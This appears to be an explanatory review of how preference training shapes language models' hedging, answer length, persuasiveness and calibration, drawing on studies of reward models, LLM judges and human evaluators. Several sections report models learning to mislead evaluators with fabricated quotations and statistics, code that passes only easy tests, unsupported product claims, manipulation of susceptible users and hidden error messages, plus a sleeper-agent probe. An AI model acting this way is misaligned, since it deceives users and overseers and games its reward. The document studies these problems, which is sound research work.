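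These differences are small, and hedging may not explain all of them, since a hedged answer could also have been less accurate or less complete than the other answer in its pair. The name of one dataset, Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise, suggests that it may not record human choices at all.

The bias was much larger in a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant trained on these datasets. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by an opening such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. According to the paper's description, the responses didn't name a city, so the scores can't depend on whether the answer was right.

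Developers usually train a reward model so that a score difference d means a judge would pick the higher-scoring answer with probability 1/(1 + e^−d). The gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings would therefore mean that judges choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. The annotators' actual preference was far weaker, so either the reward model exaggerated their bias or its scores for these unusual fragments are unreliable.

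The loss of hedges matters because readers are more likely to rely on an answer without one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people in the United States the openings of answers to obscure questions about capitals, and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. Participants relied on boosted answers nearly 90% of the time and on plain answers about as often, but chose to look up about 90% of the hedged ones.

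In further experiments, participants saw the full answers and learned after each one whether they had decided well. Some saw five wrong answers with boosters in the first 20 rounds. They made good decisions in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the later ones, where the wording matched the answers' accuracy. Participants who had instead seen five right answers with hedges recovered fully, making good decisions in 98% of the later rounds.

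### Newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) retested the OpenAssistant model alongside four newer ones, three from the Skywork family and one from the Allen Institute for AI. They took answers from four benchmarks and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some. These responses included an answer, unlike the fragments in the earlier test, so the researchers could separate the effect of the hedge from the effect of correctness.

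The table shows results averaged over the four benchmarks. The first two columns show how often a right answer outscored a wrong, unhedged one. The last two compare the plain and hedged versions of the same right answer, split by whether the reward model scored the right answer above the wrong one when neither was hedged.

| Reward model | Right beats wrong | Right beats wrong, right answer hedged | Plain beats hedged, model can tell | Plain beats hedged, model can't tell |
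|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 50% | 40% | 70% | 54% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 59% | 28% | 99% | 91% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 76% | 53% | 97% | 92% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 73% | 46% | 98% | 94% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 75% | 52% | 95% | 74% |

Hedging the right answer lowered the OpenAssistant model's accuracy by 9.4 points and the newer models' by 22.6 to 30.6 points. Part of this contrast is misleading, because the OpenAssistant model was no better than chance even without the hedge, so its accuracy had little room to fall. But the newer models also scored the plain version higher far more consistently. Two of them scored a hedged right answer below a plain wrong one more often than above it.

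An ideal reward model would penalise hedges mainly on answers that deserve confidence. The three Skywork models scored the plain version higher almost as often when they could not identify the right answer as when they could. The Allen Institute model separated the two cases better, especially on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, where it scored the plain version higher 85% of the time when it could identify the right answer and 24% when it couldn't. These percentages show how often the plain version scored higher, but not by how much. They also depend on which questions the reward model can judge correctly, which may differ from the questions the assistant in training can answer correctly.

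Fein and colleagues removed most of the bias without retraining. They subtracted the average hidden state for plain answers from the average for hedged ones to get a direction associated with hedging, then removed each answer's component along that direction. The accuracy penalty shrank to between −3.6 and 1.8 points. Skywork Llama 8B now scored the plain version higher in 65% of cases where it could rank the answers and 39% of cases where it couldn't. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. They did not train an assistant with the corrected scores, so it isn't known whether one would hedge in the right places.

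### From scores to habits

In RLHF, developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from where it started. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, explain that the penalty keeps the model from drifting into gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, derives the distribution that would best satisfy this objective:

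π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref(y|x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, r is the reward, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO trains the model toward the same distribution.

Suppose that adding a hedge always changes the reward by the same amount, Δr. In the ratio of hedged to plain answers Z(x) cancels, which leaves

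odds of a hedge after training = odds before × exp(Δr/β)

If a hedge lowers the reward by 0.23 and β is 0.1, the exponent is −2.3 and the odds fall tenfold.

If a model hedges on 50% of the questions it can't answer and 10% of those it can, the odds of a hedge are 1 to 1 and 1 to 9. Cutting these odds tenfold makes them 1 to 10 and 1 to 90, or hedging rates of 9.1% and 1.1%. Raising them tenfold makes them 10 to 1 and 10 to 9, or 91% and 53%. The table also shows how a reader should interpret an answer if the model can't answer half of the questions. The AUROC measures how well those questions can be told apart from the rest.

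| Odds of a hedge | Hedges when it doesn't know | Hedges when it knows | Chance it doesn't know, given a hedge | Chance it doesn't know, given no hedge | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% | 0.70 |
| Cut tenfold | 9.1% | 1.1% | 89% | 48% | 0.54 |
| Raised tenfold | 91% | 53% | 63% | 16% | 0.69 |

After the cut, a hedge is a slightly better warning than before, but it almost never appears. Answers without one are right only about half the time, and the AUROC of 0.54 is close to the 0.56 that Sadi and colleagues measured for unprompted hedges. After the increase, a hedge is weak evidence of an error because the model hedges on more than half of the questions it can answer. The AUROC hardly changes, though, because answers without a hedge are more likely to be right than before. The increase could do more damage to a model that already hedged on most questions,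 since it would end up hedging on nearly all of them.

The formula also shows how a slight preference among judges can greatly change a model's behavior. If judges choose the plain version of an answer 55% of the time, the reward difference is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. With β at 0.1, this would cut the odds of a hedge by a factor of about seven.

Real training stops before it reaches the ideal distribution, and developers often rescale rewards, so the formula can't predict an assistant's behaviour from the OpenAssistant scores. The calculation also assumes that a hedge gains or loses the same amount of reward whether or not the model knows the answer. If a reward instead raised the odds of hedging tenfold on unknown questions and cut them tenfold on known ones, the hedging rates would be 91% and 1.1%, and a hedge would be a very good sign that the model didn't know the answer. The Skywork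 results suggest that the equal-reward assumption is a reasonable approximation for some recent reward models.

### Language models as judges

Many developers save money by having a language model label the pairs. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five language models as judges. It added hedges or boosters to existing answers to trivia questions and gave each judge the correct answer for comparison. The table shows how often each judge accepted GPT-4's right answers.

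| Judge | Plain | With a booster | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |

All of the five judges except GPT-4 Turbo followed the order of the OpenAssistant scores, with plain answers first, boosted ones second and hedged ones last. The judges may have rejected some hedged answers because they looked like refusals, since the added hedges include phrases like "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but".

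Human judges did not show this bias. On 100 of the answers, they were 87.3% accurate for the plain and boosted versions and 87.0% for the hedged ones. This is consistent with the bias that Zhou and colleagues found in human labels, because these judges had the correct answer and only had to check for a match. Preference annotators often have no answer key and decide which text is better overall, so they may also prefer a persuasive wrong answer.

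Hedging could reverse a comparison between two models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, it won 22.8% of the time.

### Labels that reward hedges

Preference labels can also favor hedging. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, examined VLFeedback, a dataset of models' answers to questions about images, rated by GPT-4V. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 2,664 hedges, 1.48 times as many as the 1,794 in the rejected answers.

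DPO on labels of this kind made LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open-weight model, hedge far more. On AMBER, a benchmark that tests image descriptions for invented objects, the count of forms of "seem" rose from 82 to 315. Across three benchmarks, total hedges rose by a factor of 2.3. These are raw counts, so longer answers could explain part of the increase.

| Benchmark | Hedges before DPO | Hedges after DPO | Answers with a hedge, before | Answers with a hedge, after |
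|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 1,413 | 3,075 | 79% | 98% |
| Object HalBench | 441 | 1,046 | 77% | 100% |
| MMHal-Bench | 20 | 142 | 11% | 55% |

On MMHal-Bench, the odds that an answer contained a hedge rose almost exactly tenfold, as in the worked example. On Object HalBench, every answer contained a hedge after training, so readers could no longer learn anything from whether an answer had one. They might still learn something from which claims were hedged, because a description contains many claims and the model need not hedge them all. Liang and colleagues did not test whether the added hedges were attached to the doubtful claims.

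The labels seem to be responsible for the effect on hedging, since it disappeared when the researchers instead preferred the answer whose internal features best matched those of the image. Preferred and rejected answers then contained nearly the same number of hedges, with a ratio of 1.02.

They also tested newer judges directly by rewriting 96 answers without changing any claim about the image. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all scored the rewritten answers slightly higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on average. But the rewriting added hedges along with an introductory phrase and a closing sentence of filler, so the extra text, rather than the hedges, may have raised the scores.

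The task probably explains much of the difference from the trivia results. A judge with the correct answer to a trivia question gains nothing from a hedge, but a judge looking for invented objects may penalize "there appears to be a dog" less than "there is a dog" when the image shows no dog. If so, a model can avoid penalties by hedging, regardless of what it can detect in the image.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to write image captions, penalizes excessive hedging. It counts phrases such as "possibly" and "might be", allows a number that grows with the length of the caption, and multiplies the reward by e^−0.1, or about 0.905, for each one above the limit. Five excess hedges reduce the reward to 61% of its original value. This discourages hedging everything, but like the bias it counters, the penalty doesn't depend on what the model knows, so a justified hedge above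 the limit lowers the reward as much as an empty one.

The instructions given to judges can also affect whether hedging is rewarded. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, point out that the judges for two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 preference mixture, rate honesty as well as helpfulness. Under UltraFeedback's definition of honesty, models should "express uncertainty towards the given problem". A judge who follows it could reward hedges on the same kind of text question where other judges punish them. How well those hedges signal uncertainty would depend on whether the judge can recognise which answers deserve doubt.

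### Length

The best-known stylistic bias in preference training is towards longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) studied RLHF in three settings and found that most of the increase in reward came from longer responses. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary reward models.

Developers have since tried to correct for length in the DPO objective, the reward model and the choice of training data. Fein and colleagues tested the result on school mathematics problems by comparing a wrong solution to each problem with a right one, then with a padded version of the right one. The right solutions averaged 171 words and the padded versions 477.

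| Reward model | Right solution wins | Right solution wins when padded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The OpenAssistant model showed the classic bias toward length. It usually scored padded solutions higher, but couldn't tell right solutions from wrong ones of similar length. The newer models showed a bias against length and sometimes ranked a short wrong solution above a long right one. Some of the lower scores for padded solutions could be justified if the language model that padded them also introduced mistakes.

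A few extra words in a sentence can raise the newer models' scores, even where a solution nearly three times as long lowers them. Zamaraeva and colleagues gave four Skywork models sentences from research papers with and without a clause beginning "rather than". All four scored the longer version higher on average, and replacing the clause with a different one of the same length kept more than half of the gain. The extra clause also adds content, so this isn't a pure test of length.

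Length can still indicate uncertainty after training that favors longer answers in general. Suppose a model's answers average 200 words when it knows the answer and 220 when it doesn't, and lengths in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. Length then has an AUROC of 0.76. If every word adds 0.01 to the reward and β is 0.1, then under the formula each curve shifts by the reward per word times the variance, divided by β, which is 0.01 × 400 / 0.1 = 40 words. Both curves shift equally, so the AUROC stays at 0.76.

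A fixed length cutoff would still fail after training, because it would flag nearly every answer. Before training, flagging answers over 210 words would catch 69% of answers to questions beyond the model's knowledge and 31% of the rest. After training, the same cutoff would flag 99% of the first group and 93% of the second.

When judges reward length, training lengthens the more variable group of answers more, which changes how well length signals uncertainty. If answer length varies most when the model knows the subject well, perhaps because it can give either a single name or a full explanation, those shorter answers will approach the others in length and the AUROC will fall. If it varies most when the model doesn't know the subject, the gap will widen. Judges may also stop rewarding length beyond a certain point, in which case both groups could end up near that length.

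The arithmetic for hedges also applies to a yes-or-no rule for length, such as the cutoff of more than three tokens that Zhang and colleagues used for short answers. If training makes padding more common everywhere, a padded answer is weaker evidence of missing knowledge, and a short one is stronger evidence that the model knows the answer. If a newer reward model penalizes padding everywhere, the remaining padded answers are stronger evidence of missing knowledge, but more of the model's guesses will be as short as its correct answers.

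## Human evaluators and persuasive wrong answers

Preference training can remove hedges from answers a model is unsure of. It might also add things readers associate with knowledge, such as quotations, statistics and a consistent argument. If evaluators can't check an answer, a model can earn reward for sounding informed whether or not the answer is right.

### Judging answers against the clock

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators. Their reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. A model fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B chose between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model based on DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed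 all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

The researchers then trained the models with RLHF. For reading, they tried a task-specific reward model, which was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and a general one, which was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

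Thirty-five freelancers, all native English speakers, judged answers to the reading questions. They had the passage and three minutes per answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it and write their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
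|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed. With the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment. The last row of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the wrong answers it compares are to the same questions.

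With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were less accurate than chance. Since roughly half of the answers were right, they must have accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because the error rate rose for at least 71% of evaluators in each setting, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds versus 540).

The time limit probably matters a great deal, at least for reading. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at normal speed, so the freelancers could only skim it and had to rely on the model's argument. Wen and colleagues did not test longer limits or more expert evaluators.

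### What the wrong answers looked like

Before RLHF, many wrong answers were easy to spot. Some cited irrelevant or nonsensical evidence, and one switched from defending option A to defending option B. Faulty programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, or contained code that would obviously crash in unusual cases.

After RLHF, the model's arguments were more consistent and their mistakes more subtle. One question asked what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, and the model wrongly answered, both before and after RLHF, that publishers would gain money. It first argued in general terms about savings and subscriptions. After RLHF, its argument included what looked like quotations from the passage, with a figure of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. Wen and colleagues class this evidence as fabricated, but the evaluator wrote that the "statement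 and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". In other cases, the model picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong option.

Counting hedges would not have revealed any of this, because in several of the published examples the answers from before and after RLHF both open with "I think Answer B is right".

The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so the students relied more on their own tests. In one case, the earlier program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test the evaluator wrote. The later program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. We would expect this from a reward that depends on two easy tests.

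### A probe for deliberate deception

Wen and colleagues also tested whether a probe of the model's hidden states could detect errors that people missed. An earlier probe had detected, with an AUROC of 0.993, flawed code from a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write such code when a trigger appears. That probe used the difference between a model's hidden states for true and false answers to questions like "Are you a helpful AI?" Wen and colleagues replaced this comparison with a small neural network and tried many settings, but even the best version did little better than chance on the programs written after RLHF.

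They conclude that methods for detecting deliberately induced deception may not work on misleading answers that emerge from training. But the probe may have failed because there was no deception to find. A sleeper agent has to recognise its trigger, whereas a model that learned to pass easy tests may have no internal sign that its program fails harder ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about probes trained directly on right and wrong answers.

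### The missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems. In the reading task, the reward models did not receive the passage, so they could not check answers against it, and the model being trained received only the beginning. Using GPT-4o as a judge, Chandna and colleagues estimated that about 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the questions. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could raise its reward mainly by becoming more persuasive.

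They reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model: reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. Then they gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 8B and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% at the end of the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

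This is strong evidence that the original setup exaggerated the problem, but it doesn't show that the repaired training is harmless. A model's remaining errors can become more convincing even as it becomes more accurate. Only human evaluators could show whether that happened, and Chandna and colleagues ran no human study. They also didn't repeat the programming experiment, though they found that about a third of its problem descriptions had been cut short.

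Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators often can't check everything either. An appendix table in their paper shows that the reward models weren't given the passage, but the main text describes the setup as a standard RLHF pipeline. The experiment is better read as a test of what happens when the reward can't distinguish true answers from false ones. It is not known how often this happens in commercial training.

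Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they distinguish between paid annotators, who usually provide the feedback in RLHF, and users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied simulated user feedback and found that models learned to manipulate susceptible users even when only 2% of users were susceptible.

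### Claims about facts the model doesn't have

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model may have answered wrongly because it lacked the relevant information or made a mistake. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) controlled what information the model had. In its experiment, a shopping assistant had a table of product features that the customer couldn't see. The table listed the feature the customer wanted as present, listed it as absent or left it unspecified. These are Llama 3 8B's claims about the feature before and after RLHF.

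| What the table contained | Claimed the feature was present | Said it was unknown | Claimed it was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

If the three situations are equally common, then before RLHF the table supported 73% of the claims that a feature was present, but afterwards it supported only 39%. Admissions of ignorance were still a fairly good sign that the entry was missing, but they fell from 32% to 6% of all replies.

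The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers. After RLHF, its claims matched these beliefs much less closely. The training seems to have changed the model's claims more than its beliefs. Evasive phrases such as "many experts say" also became more common, so vague language and unsupported claims can increase together.

The reward here was unusually easy to exploit. Another language model simulated the customer and rated the conversation before being shown whether the product had the feature, so claiming that the product had it earned a high rating even if the claim was false.

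### Longer explanations and readers' trust

Length alone can make an answer more convincing. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each person judged answers to 40 questions, either multiple-choice exam questions or short trivia, using only the model's text. In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their usual style. The table compares how well the readers' estimates and the models' own probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

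| AUROC | Model's probability | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. This could be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence.

The second experiment varied the length of the explanation and how sure the model said it was ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure"). Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest replies gave only the answer and the level of certainty, in about nine words. Readers trusted answers with long explanations most and answers with no explanation least. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, since their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations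 and 0.57 with none.

Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the expressions of certainty without regard to the model's confidence. When they analysed only the cases where the expression matched the confidence, readers distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than with the usual explanations. On the exam questions, this did not improve readers' own answers, probably because they didn't know enough to correct the model.

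Steyvers and colleagues suggest that RLHF may produce overly convincing explanations because annotators like detailed ones, but they did not compare models before and after RLHF. Their result still shows why a length bias in preference labels could be harmful.

More text isn't always useless, though. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. The paper's accuracy figures imply these acceptance rates:

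| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The paper concludes that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. But in its own data, traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2. People who saw traces judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as those who saw arguments on both sides. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

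### Does better oversight remove the incentive?

To test whether better rewards would stop models from learning to mislead, Wen and colleagues rewarded their models only for correct answers. Accuracy improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the flawed rewards. But the reading model's arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "not sure". *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner and Chen, 2024) similarly found that training only for correct answers can make solutions to school mathematics problems harder to check.

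To remedy this, they trained a model to write correct solutions that a smaller model could verify. People working under time limits also checked these solutions more accurately. This kind of training reduces accuracy somewhat, so *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes having a separate model rewrite finished solutions to make them easier to check.

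Evaluators can also wait to rate an answer until they know its consequences. *RLHS* (2025), from the same team as the shopping assistant, simulated the purchase and showed the evaluator whether the product met the customer's needs before asking for a rating. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the benefit to customers fell below zero, meaning they would have been better off buying nothing. With delayed ratings, both rose. The method depends on a simulation that can reveal the truth, which is much easier to build for a missing product feature than for an obscure historical claim.

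Making evaluators more suspicious may not work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses an agent that runs commands while the evaluator sees only a log. If the evaluator trusts a clean log too much, RLHF can favour hiding error messages. If the evaluator is too sceptical, it can favour needlessly detailed logs that prove the work was done. The extra length would then result from the evaluator's distrust, regardless of what the agent knew.

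Better tools do not guarantee better judgments. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent and were often highly confident while missing hidden defects. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Neither study compared a model before and after preference training, so although they show that evaluators remain fallible, they do not show that RLHF exploits their weaknesses.

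Developers may be able to use a limited amount of careful checking effectively. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels training examples by how strict the evaluator is, then gives the model a strict label when people use the model. In one experiment, this cut the rate at which the model wrongly agreed from 47.9% to 21.6% on average. However, three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the model's original tendency to agree.

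## Confidence before and after post-training

Preference training can remove hedges from a model's answers, and it may also concentrate its probabilities on fewer answers. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that the probabilities base models assigned to multiple-choice answers roughly matched how often the models were right. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) also found that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated, and that its calibration got worse after post-training. But the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether base models are also calibrated when they write their own answers.

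### Why base models are calibrated

Their explanation starts from the loss that pre-training minimises, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text. Suppose that on some group of questions a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% and one alternative 30%, but the top answer is right only 60% of the time and the alternative the other 40%. Its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or 0.696. Lowering the top answer's probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673, so training should make that correction. It can do so only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

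If training instead rewards correct answers, the favourite receives an average reward of 0.6 and the alternative 0.4, so a model maximises its reward by always giving the favourite. A KL penalty limits this only slightly. With β at 0.1, the reward difference of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the favourite by e², or about 7.4. A model that started at a well-calibrated 60% would end up giving the favourite 92% of the time, though the favourite would still be right on only 60% of these questions.

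Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They treated the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence and checked how often that group was right. They ran over 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, whatever their size, but many post-trained models were overconfident.

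Base models lost their calibration on mathematics when they reasoned before answering. On school problems they were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but appeared in a much smaller share of the samples. This fits the theory, because a model can't predict which answer it will reach until it has worked through the problem.

A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B tested which training step harms calibration. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version that had also been through DPO, which was clearly miscalibrated. The theory also predicts this, because fine-tuning on example answers uses the same loss as pre-training, but the test was small and covered only one line of models.

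### Near-certain errors

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted the errors that would get past a filter based on token probability. They gave five base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 short questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and counted the wrong answers that scored at least 0.95. For example, Qwen3-8B named Saskatoon instead of Regina as the capital of Saskatchewan, with a score of 0.987. Two annotators checked 500 of these high-scoring errors and confirmed that 98.6% were real factual mistakes.

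In the table, "near-certain" means a score of at least 0.95. The middle column is calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers in that range.

| Base → post-trained | Near-certain errors | Near-certain answers that are wrong | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% | 52.3% → 41.6% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% | 45.9% → 37.9% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
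| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% | 55.3% → 45.6% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% | 57.7% → 47.6% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% | 51.0% → 43.4% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

After post-training, near-certain errors, meaning wrong answers given with confidence above 0.95, were 10 to 35 times as common. Part of the increase comes from post-trained models giving two to four times as many near-certain answers overall. But those answers also became less reliable. Less than 4% of near-certain answers from base models were wrong, compared with 10% to 26% of those from post-trained models.

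Counting answers above a fixed threshold can also exaggerate a modest change. If a token has only one plausible alternative, a lead of 2.5 in the model's raw scores gives it a probability of 0.92 and a lead of 3 gives it 0.95, so a small shift can push many answers over the threshold. But the calibration error, which doesn't depend on that threshold, rose sharply in every pair.

The 8 to 11 point fall in accuracy in this table explains little of the rise in near-certain errors, because total errors rose by at most 24%. The fall itself may not be real, since a breakdown by dataset in the paper's appendix shows accuracy rising after post-training, for example from 45.1% to 59.6% for Mistral 7B on TriviaQA. The counts of near-certain errors also differ between tables, with 23, 38 or 63 for the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Most of these counts still show at least a tenfold increase from the base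 model to the finished assistant, but the base models made so few near-certain errors that the exact multiples mean little.

### The effect of the prompt

Huang and colleagues gave the base models an instruction to answer with only a name, followed by two solved examples. They gave the post-trained models the same instruction in the models' usual chat format, without examples. To separate the effect of the format from that of training, they also gave three post-trained models the questions without the chat format.

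| Near-certain errors | Base model | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, no chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the chat format, the post-trained models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many errors with near certainty as the base models did. The paper concludes that weight changes account for most of the overconfidence, but removing the format eliminated about half of the increase in these errors for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama.

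This test is also imperfect. The paper describes the prompt without the chat format as identical to the base models' prompt, but the printed version contains only the question and "A:", with no instruction or examples. Nakkiran and colleagues treated the two kinds of model more equally by giving both five examples, though the post-trained ones also received formatting instructions. They also tested larger models, which makes it less likely that overconfidence is limited to models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

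The chat format may be part of the problem as well as a confound in the experiment. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears in the conversation as their own than when the user supplies it. People almost always use assistants in chat format, so figures measured with it are closer to what users encounter.

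### Which training step does the damage

Huang and colleagues also followed two open model lines whose developers had released the intermediate versions. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1 8B, provides the cleaner comparison. Its answers average about three tokens at every stage, so changes in length can't distort the results. Its final training stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

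| Stage | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Near-certain answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4.1% |
| After fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8.0% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 11.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13.5% |

Every stage added errors made with near certainty, even fine-tuning, which did little harm to calibration in the experiment by Nakkiran and colleagues. Fine-tuning may keep a model calibrated on text like its training examples but not on obscure trivia. The two studies also measured confidence differently, one by repeated sampling and the other by token probability.

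The other model line leads from Mistral 7B to Zephyr, an assistant trained with DPO. Near-certain errors fell from 186 to 13 after fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. The fall seems to be an artefact of the fine-tuned model answering in sentences, because ordinary variation in wording lowered its average token probability. With the threshold at 0.80 instead of 0.95, it made slightly more errors above the threshold than the base model. Huang and colleagues try to avoid this problem by measuring only the first token's entropy, which fell at both steps. But a model that answers in sentences may begin with "The" whatever the answer, so its first-token entropy need not reflect its uncertainty about the fact.

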